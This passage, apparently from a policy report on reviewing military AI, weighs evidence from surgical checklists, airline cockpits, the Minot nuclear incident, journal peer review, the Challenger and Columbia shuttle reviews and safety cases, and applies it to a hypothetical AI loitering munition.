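Accident inquiries provide the most detail. Investigators can read the package, interview the people who signed it and establish which warning they overlooked. But inquiries follow failures, so they cover only what reviews missed. In the invented example, investigators who studied faulty systems in service would find that reviewers had approved every one of them, whether the detection rate was 30 percent or 80. Inquiries are also prone to hindsight bias. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and a doubtful sentence on page 200 looks like a clear warning once the weapon has hit the wrong vehicle. Investigators can correct for part of this bias by checking how often the same sentence appears in the packages of similar systems that never failed.

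## Do checklists catch serious failures?

Researchers have measured checklists more thoroughly than most other forms of review. They have compared hospitals before and after they adopted checklists, watched airline crews at work, and given inspectors documents with known faults. Military investigators have traced how several crews in a row failed to notice nuclear warheads. None of this evidence concerns machine learning.

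People use checklists for two different purposes. A reminder checklist lists known steps for someone in the middle of a task. For example, a soldier about to launch the hypothetical loitering munition might confirm that the search square on the screen matches the one in the order. A review checklist guides people looking for unknown faults in somebody else's work. A typical item might read "Has the developer tested the system under realistic conditions?" The soldier can see within seconds whether the squares match, but the reviewer has to decide what counts as realistic. A reviewer can therefore tick the box in good faith while the munition's model still mistakes fuel trucks for launchers.

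### Surgery

The best-known evidence for reminder checklists comes from operating rooms. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization list at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams stopped before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the sponge count. The researchers counted deaths and major complications before and after the hospitals adopted the list.

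Ontario then provided a much larger test, because its health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterward.

Both of these studies were before-and-after comparisons. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Arvid Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial at two Norwegian hospitals. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all departments start without the checklist and adopt it in a random order. Departments still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started.

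| Study | Setting | Operations without / with checklist | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Eight hospitals in eight countries | 3,733 / 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 109,341 / 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | Five specialties at two Norwegian hospitals | 2,212 / 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

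Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted complications. At the eight hospitals, trained data collectors followed patients and found surgical wound infections in 6.2 percent of them before the checklist. The Ontario researchers used administrative records, which showed such infections in 0.61 percent of patients. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since about 60 percent went home the same day and a fifth were having eye surgery. The lower risk probably doesn't account for a tenfold gap. If the records missed many infections, an improvement would have been harder to see.

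Deaths are much harder to miss. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20 percent cut in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so checklists may have had a modest benefit there, but not the near-halving seen at the eight hospitals. If the small drop in Ontario was real, it came to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which is well worth a few minutes of talking per operation.

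Anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the improvement in the eight-hospital study. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this problem, but they also chose hospitals where administrators supported the project and a local investigator led it, so the people introducing the checklist were very enthusiastic about it. The Norwegian trial accounts better for other changes over time. However, it randomized the order of only five specialties, so an unlucky order could distort the result, and the surgical teams knew when they were using the checklist.

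Defenders of the checklist also argue that many teams in Ontario didn't really use it. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Dr. Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted this in an editorial. The figures also date from the first half of 2013, about two years or more after the operations that Urbach and colleagues studied. A nurse can also truthfully record a completed checklist even if the surgeon wasn't listening.

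This explanation is plausible, but people could use it to excuse any disappointing result unless someone independently measures how the checklist is used. It also gives an official who plans to make a checklist mandatory little reason for confidence, because the results will depend on how people actually use it.

Low initial risk explains at most part of the difference. In the four hospitals in rich countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, complications fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent. Deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be chance. Ontario's emergency patients faced a much higher risk than its other patients, but the fall in their death rate, from 4.51 to 4.12 percent, could also be chance.

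The results for individual hospitals better show how a checklist might work. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and wound infections dropped from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Staff had known what to do but often hadn't done it. At a hospital in a rich country, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94 percent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Perhaps the introductions and briefings helped in ways that the six measures didn't capture, or something other than the checklist changed. Haynes and colleagues could not rule out that people did better because they knew they were being studied, although having an observer in the room made no difference to the results.

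Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covered 25 studies in 2016 and found mixed results, as its title says. In one of those studies, Tillman and colleagues looked at 6,935 American operations. Infections after colorectal surgery fell by half, but deaths stayed at about 1 percent and infections after other kinds of surgery did not change significantly. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, from 2024, covers 13 studies, none of them a randomized trial. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* describes how Berry, Edmondson and colleagues responded to uneven results across whole regions. They built a twelve-part program for changing how surgical teams behave and offered it to every hospital in South Carolina. If a checklist needs that much support, the checklist itself is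 only a small part of the intervention.

A reminder checklist seems able to prevent a lot of harm where people often omit a known, important step. The benefit is smaller and harder to detect where they already perform the step, or tick the box without doing it.

### In the cockpit

Airline pilots go through reminder checklists several times on every flight, so they have far more practice than a soldier is likely to get with a new weapon. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights and noted every departure from written procedure, however minor. He counted 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight, with 194 in using checklists, 391 in monitoring (such as calling out altitudes) and 314 in operating the aircraft. The crew, or someone else such as an air traffic controller, caught 18 percent of the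 deviations.

The deviations were less serious than they sound. One airline's ten checklists had 197 items, and a pilot could get each item wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman estimated that the error rate was probably well under 1 percent per opportunity. On the 31 flights where they traced the consequences, 89 percent of deviations only weakened a safeguard, and about 9 percent put the aircraft in a state the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed.

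The closest available figure to a detection rate for checklists is 35 percent, not 18 percent. It is the share of errors in operating the aircraft that were caught by checklists, monitoring and other people combined. For wrongly set systems, the kind of error that many checklist items address, the share was about half (32 of 62). Earlier researchers reported higher rates for all errors, 36 percent in airline audits and 63 percent in a simulator, possibly because Berman recorded even trivial slips. He was also the only observer, so nobody could check his counts.

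Pilots were worse at catching mistakes in using the checklist itself. They or others corrected 28 of the 194, or 14 percent. In 43 cases, a pilot answered an item without looking, answered before looking or gave the wrong answer. One captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. In 17 cases, the pilot recited the list from memory. In another 48, the crew skipped the initial round of setting switches and used the checklist to set them instead, so critical switches didn't get the second look that the checklist is meant to provide.

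Dismukes and Berman call their explanations somewhat speculative, but the explanations fit most people's experience of routine tasks. A pilot who set a switch a minute ago may answer from memory instead of checking, and may confuse that memory with one from an earlier flight. A pilot who has seen the switch in the right place on thousands of flights can look straight at a wrong setting and see the expected one. The spoken answer may also become automatic. Reading out every line of a familiar list feels slow and awkward, particularly when the aircraft is due to leave.

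Reliable automation probably also makes flight crews less careful about checks. Crews missed or delayed a required call at 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude about a third of the time, often making it only after an automatic chime. The chime nearly always works, but it may not sound if somebody has entered the wrong settings, which is when the crew most needs the call.

Rank seems to matter too. Captains who were monitoring caught 28 percent of the deviations made by the first officer flying, while monitoring first officers caught 12 percent of the captain's. Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or noticed them and kept quiet. A similar gap is likely when an army relies on a private to correct a lieutenant.

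These lapses occasionally kill people. In August 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with the cabin pressurization switched to manual. They missed the setting during their preflight procedures, the checklist before starting the engines, and the checklist after takeoff. The pilots evidently passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists 27 major U.S. airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 caused mainly by crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and then failed to catch the omission with the checklist. Like any record of accidents, this list does not give a detection rate.

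### The missiles at Minot

Military crews have skipped checks when the potential consequences were much worse. On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The warheads were missing for more than a day before anyone noticed, according to The New Atlantis (2008).

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes how nuclear warheads got past four required checks at Minot. A bomber was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six on a pylon under each wing. Staff had swapped one pylon for another in the movement plan, but the documents that crews used day to day still listed the original pylon, which still had its warheads. Because missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside, procedure required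 four groups to check the payloads: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the bomber's own crew. The first group did not check properly, and the other three did not follow the procedure either.

The bomber's radar navigator looked at one missile. In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Major General Douglas Raaberg found that this missile was on the pylon without warheads. Looking at one missile on each pylon would have exposed the mistake, because all six warheads were on the other pylon.

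If four checks each missed one mistake in ten, and they failed independently, all four would miss only one mistake in 10,000. But the four groups at Minot probably all believed that no nuclear weapons were involved, and each could assume that the people before them had looked. A fifth check by people who thought the same would have added very little. Similarly, an extra review panel adds very little if it reads the same documentation package as the others.

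The checks had been weakening for years. Crews had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. Checking the storage building properly took about 45 minutes, and the towing crew had begun hooking up the trailer during the check to save time. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signature against serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands. Some crew members didn't think "verify" on their checklists meant a physical check. Inspectors noticed none of these changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reported that General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board inquiry, told senators the scope of the inspections was "too thin".

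Sign-off had also weakened. Raaberg found that officers and section representatives at Minot signed a cover sheet approving each week's maintenance schedule after seeing only summary slides. Nobody at the meeting went through the full schedule, so the signatures were almost no evidence that it listed the right missiles.

The check itself was sound, however. A crew at Barksdale found the warheads by following the procedure. The incident is weak evidence of how well such checks usually work, because it is unclear how many earlier mistakes the crews at Minot had caught. But it does show that a military unit can let four checks on nuclear weapons lapse at once without its inspectors noticing.

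### Looking for unknown faults

Review checklists have a weaker record. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) gave 48 graduate students, in teams of three, documents that described what a piece of software had to do and contained known faults. Some students read them with no set method, some used a checklist, and the rest used "scenarios". In the scenario teams, each member followed a different procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data or missing or ambiguous functions.

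Teams using the scenario method detected roughly 35 percent more faults than teams using the alternatives, so a team that would otherwise have found 40 of 100 faults would find about 54. Students with scenarios were better at finding the faults they had been told to look for and no worse at finding others. Students with the checklist did no better than students with no method. Team meetings to pool results produced no net gain, because the new faults found there were offset by faults that students had already found but failed to mention.

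Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with professional developers and reached much the same conclusions. But Sandahl and colleagues (1998), in *An Extended Replication of an Experiment for Assessing Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, used the same materials with 24 undergraduates and found no significant advantage for scenarios over checklists. Which document the students read mattered more than the method. Sandahl and colleagues suggested that their students may have lacked the skill to benefit from scenarios. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio had also failed to confirm the advantage a year earlier.

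The case for scenarios is therefore unsettled. But the contrary results give little support to checklists, because inexperienced students doing about as well with checklists as with scenarios doesn't show that checklists are better than no method. A likely reason checklists did poorly is that a general checklist gives three reviewers the same long list of problems to look for without explaining how to find them, so the reviewers tend to find the same easy faults.

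Reviewers in these experiments also had an easier task than reviewers of military AI would have. The faults were in the text, where a careful reader could in principle find them, whereas a neural network's faults may never appear in the documentation package.

### What a checklist for military AI could catch

If the civilian results carry over at all, reminder checklists should help most with items with a visible right answer. The munition's crew could confirm that the model version on the screen is the approved one, that the time limit and search square match the order, and that the weather is within the range that testers covered. The weather check could stop a unit from using a munition in snow when testers had tried it only in the desert. The benefit depends on how often crews get these things wrong without a checklist, and nobody seems to have published that rate.

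Checklist items need careful wording. "Verify software" is as easy to misread as "verify" was at Minot, whereas "read the version number aloud from the munition's screen" is hard to do without looking. Software could also make some of the checks and block a launch if the version is wrong. Dismukes and Berman favor electronic checklists that sense how a switch is set, but they also cite the airliner that crashed on takeoff from Madrid in 2008, when the crew had not set the flaps and the automatic warning did not sound. Keeping a human check therefore seems wise for the few settings that could cause a serious failure.

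Armies could test fairly cheaply whether crews actually do the checks by having an instructor load the wrong model version before some exercises and count how often the crew notices.

Review checklists, including the questions in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, will probably catch gaps in the evidence, such as a type of error that nobody counted, but not a fault that no trial has exposed. People also write checklists largely from failures they already know about, so a decoy that nobody has imagined won't be on the list.

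Giving reviewers different jobs may help. One could compare the test plan with the deployment plan, another could recalculate the reliability claims, and a third could run the model on pictures the contractor has never seen. Experiments give mixed support for dividing the work this way, but the first two jobs need no more reviewers than having everyone fill in the same form. The third takes more effort but produces new evidence.

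People who want faster fielding have a fair complaint about long checklists. Dismukes and Berman note that one aircraft manufacturer keeps its lists short, partly because pilots are more likely to use a short list properly. Supporters of strict review can answer that a lack of proven benefit is a poor reason to drop a check that takes little effort. Ontario's checklist may have saved dozens of lives even though its effect was too small to detect with confidence. Both sides should want officials to remove useless items openly. At Minot, the crews shortened the procedure themselves, and their superiors went on assuming that four groups were checking for warheads.

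## Do review panels catch serious failures?

A panel of experts can follow up an odd answer, demand another test or refuse to approve, so it should be better than a checklist at finding faults that nobody listed in advance. The best measurements of how much experts notice come from medical journals, and some of the fullest records of panels at work come from the Space Shuttle program. Neither kind of evidence concerns machine learning or weapons.

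### Papers with planted errors

Medical journals ask outside experts to look for faults in a paper before publication. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process* (2024). The researchers asked some reviewers to sign their reports, and those who signed found slightly fewer weaknesses than those who didn't, though the difference could be due to chance. This result gives little support to the idea that signing makes people read more carefully, although an official approving a weapon has more to lose than a journal reviewer.

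Training helps reviewers catch errors, but only a little. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them, months apart, to about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-teaching package and a third got nothing. On the second paper, the trained groups found about three of the nine errors and the untrained group found 2.1. About six months after the training, the remaining difference between the trained and untrained groups could have been due to chance. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported that reviewers across all groups found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Cochrane's *What are the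 benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covers ten trials and also reports at most a slight gain, with little confidence in most of the evidence.

On the second paper, 76 percent of the untrained group correctly recommended rejection, although they had missed about seven of the nine errors. A weapon with many faults may likewise fail a review that misses most of them, but a weapon with only one serious fault is more likely to pass. If each reviewer has a 29 percent chance of finding any given error, as in the first paper, one reviewer will miss a lone error 71 percent of the time, and three will all miss it 36 percent of the time, or more often if they tend to miss the same errors. Training raised the rejection rate to between 84 and 92 percent, but all three papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether trained reviewers had become more accurate or only harsher.

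Reviewing a paper is in some ways harder than reviewing a weapon. The journal reviewers worked alone and couldn't order a new experiment. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers seldom see the data or the computer code. Some of the BMJ's reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to recommend rejection. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, objected in Times Higher Education that such experiments strip peer review of its social context. A weapons panel, by contrast, has staff, specialists and meetings where someone can press for an answer.

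In other ways, the journal reviewers had an easier task than a weapons panel does. As in the experiments on software inspections, every planted error was in the text. Journal reviewers also don't work for the authors, while a weapons panel gets most of its information from the program under review. Even so, 68 percent of reviewers in another experiment failed to notice that a fictitious paper's results didn't support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. A small preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress suggests that BMJ reviewers deal well with errors in how researchers carried out a study, but less well with errors in the thinking behind it. A weapons panel with the same weakness would check the test results against the specification without asking whether the specification suits the war in which the system will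 be used.

### What the Challenger panels heard

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second intended as a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

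Engineers had doubted the booster joint for more than eight years before the Challenger accident. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although it was designed to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He repeated the objection in two memos that his branch chief signed, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found no reply to either.

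In 1980, an outside committee reviewed the joint in the space shuttle's solid rocket motor. It called the evidence inadequate and asked for full-scale tests, including motor firings at temperatures down to 40 degrees Fahrenheit. The program answered that existing and planned tests were enough, and the committee accepted the motor. Two years later, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center conceded that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had built up, so the joint broke a rule requiring backups. L. Michael Weeks, a senior NASA official, signed a waiver of that rule in March 1983, when people remembered the committee's approval but had largely forgotten its doubts. He later told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that he had relied on the committee's review.

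Before every flight, NASA held a flight readiness review on four levels. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, project managers at NASA's centers reviewed it, and the program manager in Houston collected their endorsements. About two weeks before launch, the associate administrator for space flight chaired the final panel. A separate management team dealt with problems that came up in the last 48 hours. As the review moved up the levels, the managers responsible for the boosters decided what the final panel would hear about the boosters.

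Crews recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, so engineers could measure how much of each ring had burned away. Nobody had expected the rings to burn at all. The commission compared the damage recorded for each flight with what the final panel heard.

| Flight | Damage | What the final panel heard at a later review |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches burned off a primary ring | Nothing |
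| 41-B, February 1984 | Primary rings burned in two joints | Some erosion is possible and acceptable |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Two rings burned; soot past a primary ring for the first time | Erosion is "allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 (53°F, coldest so far) | Soot past the primary ring in four joints; heat reached a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk", with no mention of temperature |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches burned off a primary ring that never sealed; secondary ring burned too | Problem closed |
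| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 inches burned off a primary ring | "Within experience base" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Two primary rings burned; soot past one | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

After flight 51-C, Thiokol named cold as a factor in an 18-page analysis, but the final panel saw only one page of it. The damage on 51-B should have been even more alarming, because it far exceeded the 0.070 inches that analysts had predicted a ring could lose at most. Nobody told the panel about this discrepancy. Marshall blamed a leak test that had failed to expose the bad seal, and raised the test's pressure. But the test also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the test pressure on one type of joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent.

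Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, also imposed a "launch constraint" after 51-B, which barred further flights unless someone resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight, and the commission found that neither the program manager nor the associate administrator knew. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer recommended marking the problem as closed while his colleagues were still trying to fix it. When the commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick but contained nothing about the O-ring problems.

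But better communication might not have been enough. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing on the history of O-ring damage. They described the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" but recommended that the Shuttle keep flying, which it did. The commission thought the briefing contained enough to require a fix before the next launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, put more blame on years of poor technical decisions than on poor communication. The August briefing supports the House committee's view, although cold hardly featured in the briefing's conclusions.

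### Who had to prove what

The forecast for the night before the launch was in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened. In a bench test at 75 degrees, a ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees, it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a teleconference with Marshall, the engineers recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53 degrees, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

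Mulloy had serious arguments. Soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75 degrees, rings had sealed at 30 degrees in a test rig, and NASA had no minimum temperature for the joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the Shuttle until April. George Hardy of Marshall said that he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

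Thiokol's managers asked for a break. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After half an hour they returned and recommended launch. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the commission. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready. There is usually little evidence about a new kind of failure, so the side that has to prove its case will probably lose.

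The people on the call could have made a much stronger case from records they already had. They compared only the flights that had suffered damage, some warm and some cold, and saw no pattern. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is less than half a percent.

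The commission noted with some surprise that nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the teleconference. Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to the program manager about rough weather where ships were due to recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, because he considered it settled at his own level.

### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986) reports estimates from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones.

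The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, or 1 flight in 68. With so few losses, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights was 39 percent under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and about one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The risk surely changed as NASA altered the vehicle, so the record doesn't prove the engineers' figure correct, but the managers, who also ran the readiness reviews, were too optimistic by a factor of at least 100.

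The reviewers who approved Challenger's last launch may have taken too much reassurance from past flights, reasoning that Feynman called "a kind of Russian roulette". The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but that record is only enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that each flight had at least an 88 percent chance of success.

According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the decision to launch Challenger. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded instead that managers had largely followed the rules, and she described a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Each time engineers found unexpected damage, they analyzed it, judged it tolerable and approved the next flight. When that flight returned safely, they took this as a reason to tolerate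 the same damage again, or slightly more. Schedule pressure made this easier, and the House committee found that NASA's drive for 24 flights a year had contributed to unsafe launches. If Vaughan is right, replacing the panel's members would not have helped much, because conscientious people could have made the same decisions.

### Did the reforms work?

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint and created a safety office at headquarters, outside the Shuttle program. The next 87 flights returned safely. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on reentry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch.

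The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) described a history much like Challenger's. NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to hit the orbiter, but foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Managers came to treat the dents as a maintenance job. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. The next readiness review discussed it and approved the launch, and the deadline for explaining it slipped past Columbia's planned launch date. While Columbia was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, just as Thiokol's engineers had. It also found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for funding.

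Information about the foam problem had reached the panel, unlike the warnings about cold O-rings. A panel that has seen the same anomaly cause no harm many times may approve the next flight even when it knows the facts, so giving panels more information is at best a partial solution.

After the loss of Columbia, NASA changed its reviews again, and objections then reached the administrator. In 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the fuel tank's foam. The administrator openly overruled them, and Discovery returned safely. The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but a run that long would be quite likely even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

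### Launches that panels stopped

Panels may catch more serious faults than this evidence suggests, because it all comes from accident inquiries, which never examine a fault that a panel caught. The management team that approved Challenger's last launch had called off an attempt the day before because of crosswinds. In February 2009, a very long readiness review ended without clearing Discovery to fly, because a hydrogen valve had cracked on the previous shuttle mission and engineers couldn't yet say how dangerous another crack would be. Discovery flew in March, after more tests and inspections. The delay may have saved the crew of seven, but the valves might have held anyway.

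A count of postponed launches wouldn't show whether panels catch serious failures either, since most postponed flights would have been fine. It would help to know how often a panel raised a problem that the program had not brought to it, and what engineers found when they then disassembled the part. It is unclear whether anyone has compiled this information for the Shuttle.

Much the same organization handled the crosswinds and the cold within a day. NASA had a numerical limit for crosswinds but none for joint temperature, so anyone who wanted to launch in crosswinds above the limit would have had to argue for an exception, while the people who wanted to wait because of the cold had to argue for a delay. A limit has to be binding to shift the burden of argument in this way. The weather in the recovery area that night was outside an advisory limit, and the program manager decided to go ahead.

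### Readiness boards for military AI

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a military AI board modelled on NASA's reviews, although the Pentagon's senior review already resembles the top level of NASA's. Browne and Bailey's related proposal, *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), sets out five gates for an AI system: alignment with commanders' intent, evidence from testing, governance, data, and the readiness of its human operators. They argue the framework is practical with current tools, but they do not measure how many faulty systems it would stop.

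Browne and Bailey would sometimes let a system through with one gate only partly met, if the need was urgent and the program had recorded the shortfall and taken steps to reduce the risk. That is sensible in wartime, but NASA's 1983 waiver also recorded a shortfall, and the Shuttle flew with it for almost three years. Browne and Bailey also admit that governance can turn into box-checking. As a safeguard, they suggest checking that an AI safety board has reviewed the system and that the program has carried out the board's recommendations. The 1980 committee's experience suggests that someone outside the program should do this checking.

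Suppose testers find that the loitering munition dives on a fuel truck in 2 of 200 trials. The contractor blames low sun, and the board accepts an error rate of 1 percent. After fielding, units report a rate of 3 percent, but no friendly troops have died. If the board now accepts 3 percent as within experience, it repeats NASA's mistake with the space shuttle's O-rings. To guard against this, the board could set the limit before the trials begin and require anyone who wants to raise it to explain what causes the errors and why they will stay rare, without relying on a run of missions that ended well.

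The board would also need to hear from the testers directly. Suppose, using invented figures, that people inside a program know about 80 percent of its serious faults, half of those reach the board, and the board acts on 60 percent of what it hears. The board then stops 24 percent of the serious faults. It would stop 40 percent if it acted on everything it heard, or 48 percent if it instead heard about every fault known inside the program. The board could therefore improve with little effort by reading the testers' own failure log and asking each tester by name whether they would approve. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, a manager asked whether anyone disagreed and took silence as agreement. The board's staff should also be free to refuse a program manager, as staff are in the US Navy's submarine safety program.

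Near misses will be harder to study than they were at NASA. Engineers could inspect the burned O-rings in the Shuttle's recovered boosters, but a loitering munition destroys itself. Unless it transmits its targeting data before the dive, nobody will learn that it almost targeted the wrong vehicle.

Advocates of faster fielding can point out that several inches of readiness paperwork did not save Challenger's crew. A two-page list of unexplained failures, written by the testers, would be quicker to produce and probably more useful. Advocates of strict review can reply that waiting for a warmer day would have saved seven lives. An army at war loses more by waiting than NASA did, but that is also a reason to agree in advance on which findings will block a weapon's fielding, so that officials aren't arguing about it the night before an operation.

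The board can't meet every time a contractor retrains the model. It could instead approve the tests each update must pass and the error rate at which units must stop using the munition. It would then meet only when an update fails a test or the munition reaches that error rate.

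## Do documentation packages and safety cases catch serious failures?

NASA's panels relied on papers that other people had filtered. Even a complete package of test reports and hazard lists doesn't explain why anyone should conclude from it that a system is safe. A safety case must include that explanation. Britain made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002, and four years later it lost an aircraft after officials had signed its safety case. Neither that loss nor the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved machine learning, but recalls of AI medical devices provide some evidence about systems that use it.

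### Claim, argument, evidence

Under the definition used by the MOD, Britain's Ministry of Defence, a safety case covers only "a given application in a given environment". The author starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims, until a test, an analysis or an inspection can support each one. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, describes this explicit argument as the main novelty, because ordinary standards mostly specify only what evidence to produce. ("Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers properties such as security.)

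Suppose the contractor writes a safety case for the hypothetical loitering munition. Its top claim is that the munition is acceptably safe to use against missile launchers in a certain desert region. The contractor argues that the munition could hit the wrong thing in three ways and that each is under control.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the author takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The model attacks fewer than 1 in 100 of the other vehicles it meets | 299 passes over trucks without an attack | The trucks in the trials resemble the vehicles in the region |
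| The munition stays inside its search square | Verified code and 50 test flights | Navigation works as well under enemy jamming |
| A soldier can cancel an attack | 60 successful cancellations in 60 attempts | The soldier is watching the screen, and the radio link holds |

The false assumption could be in the first row. Suppose the testers used the army's own trucks, but one vehicle in ten in the region is a civilian water tanker, which carries a long cylinder that looks much like a missile. If the model attacks 0.2 percent of ordinary trucks and 20 percent of tankers, it will attack about 2.2 percent of the vehicles it meets, more than twice the limit. The test report and its statistics would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to assume that results for the trucks in the trials apply to the vehicles in the region.

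A reviewer is more likely to catch this in a safety case than in a bare test report, because the argument has a specific step to question. But the author must first notice the assumption. The claim that there are only three ways to hit the wrong thing also assumes that somebody has thought of every hazard, and no trial in the package tests that.

Real safety cases are much bigger. If one depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 98 percent chance of being true, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is false. Most false assumptions may be harmless, but the reviewer doesn't know which ones are. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, wonders how reliably a human reviewer can evaluate so large an argument. One response is to write the argument in formal logic, so that software can check it for gaps. Graydon (2015) found it unclear whether this improves arguments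 enough to justify the cost, and noted that fewer people would be able to read them. Software could confirm that the munition's top claim follows from the three smaller ones, but it would have no information about the tankers.

### Nimrod XV230

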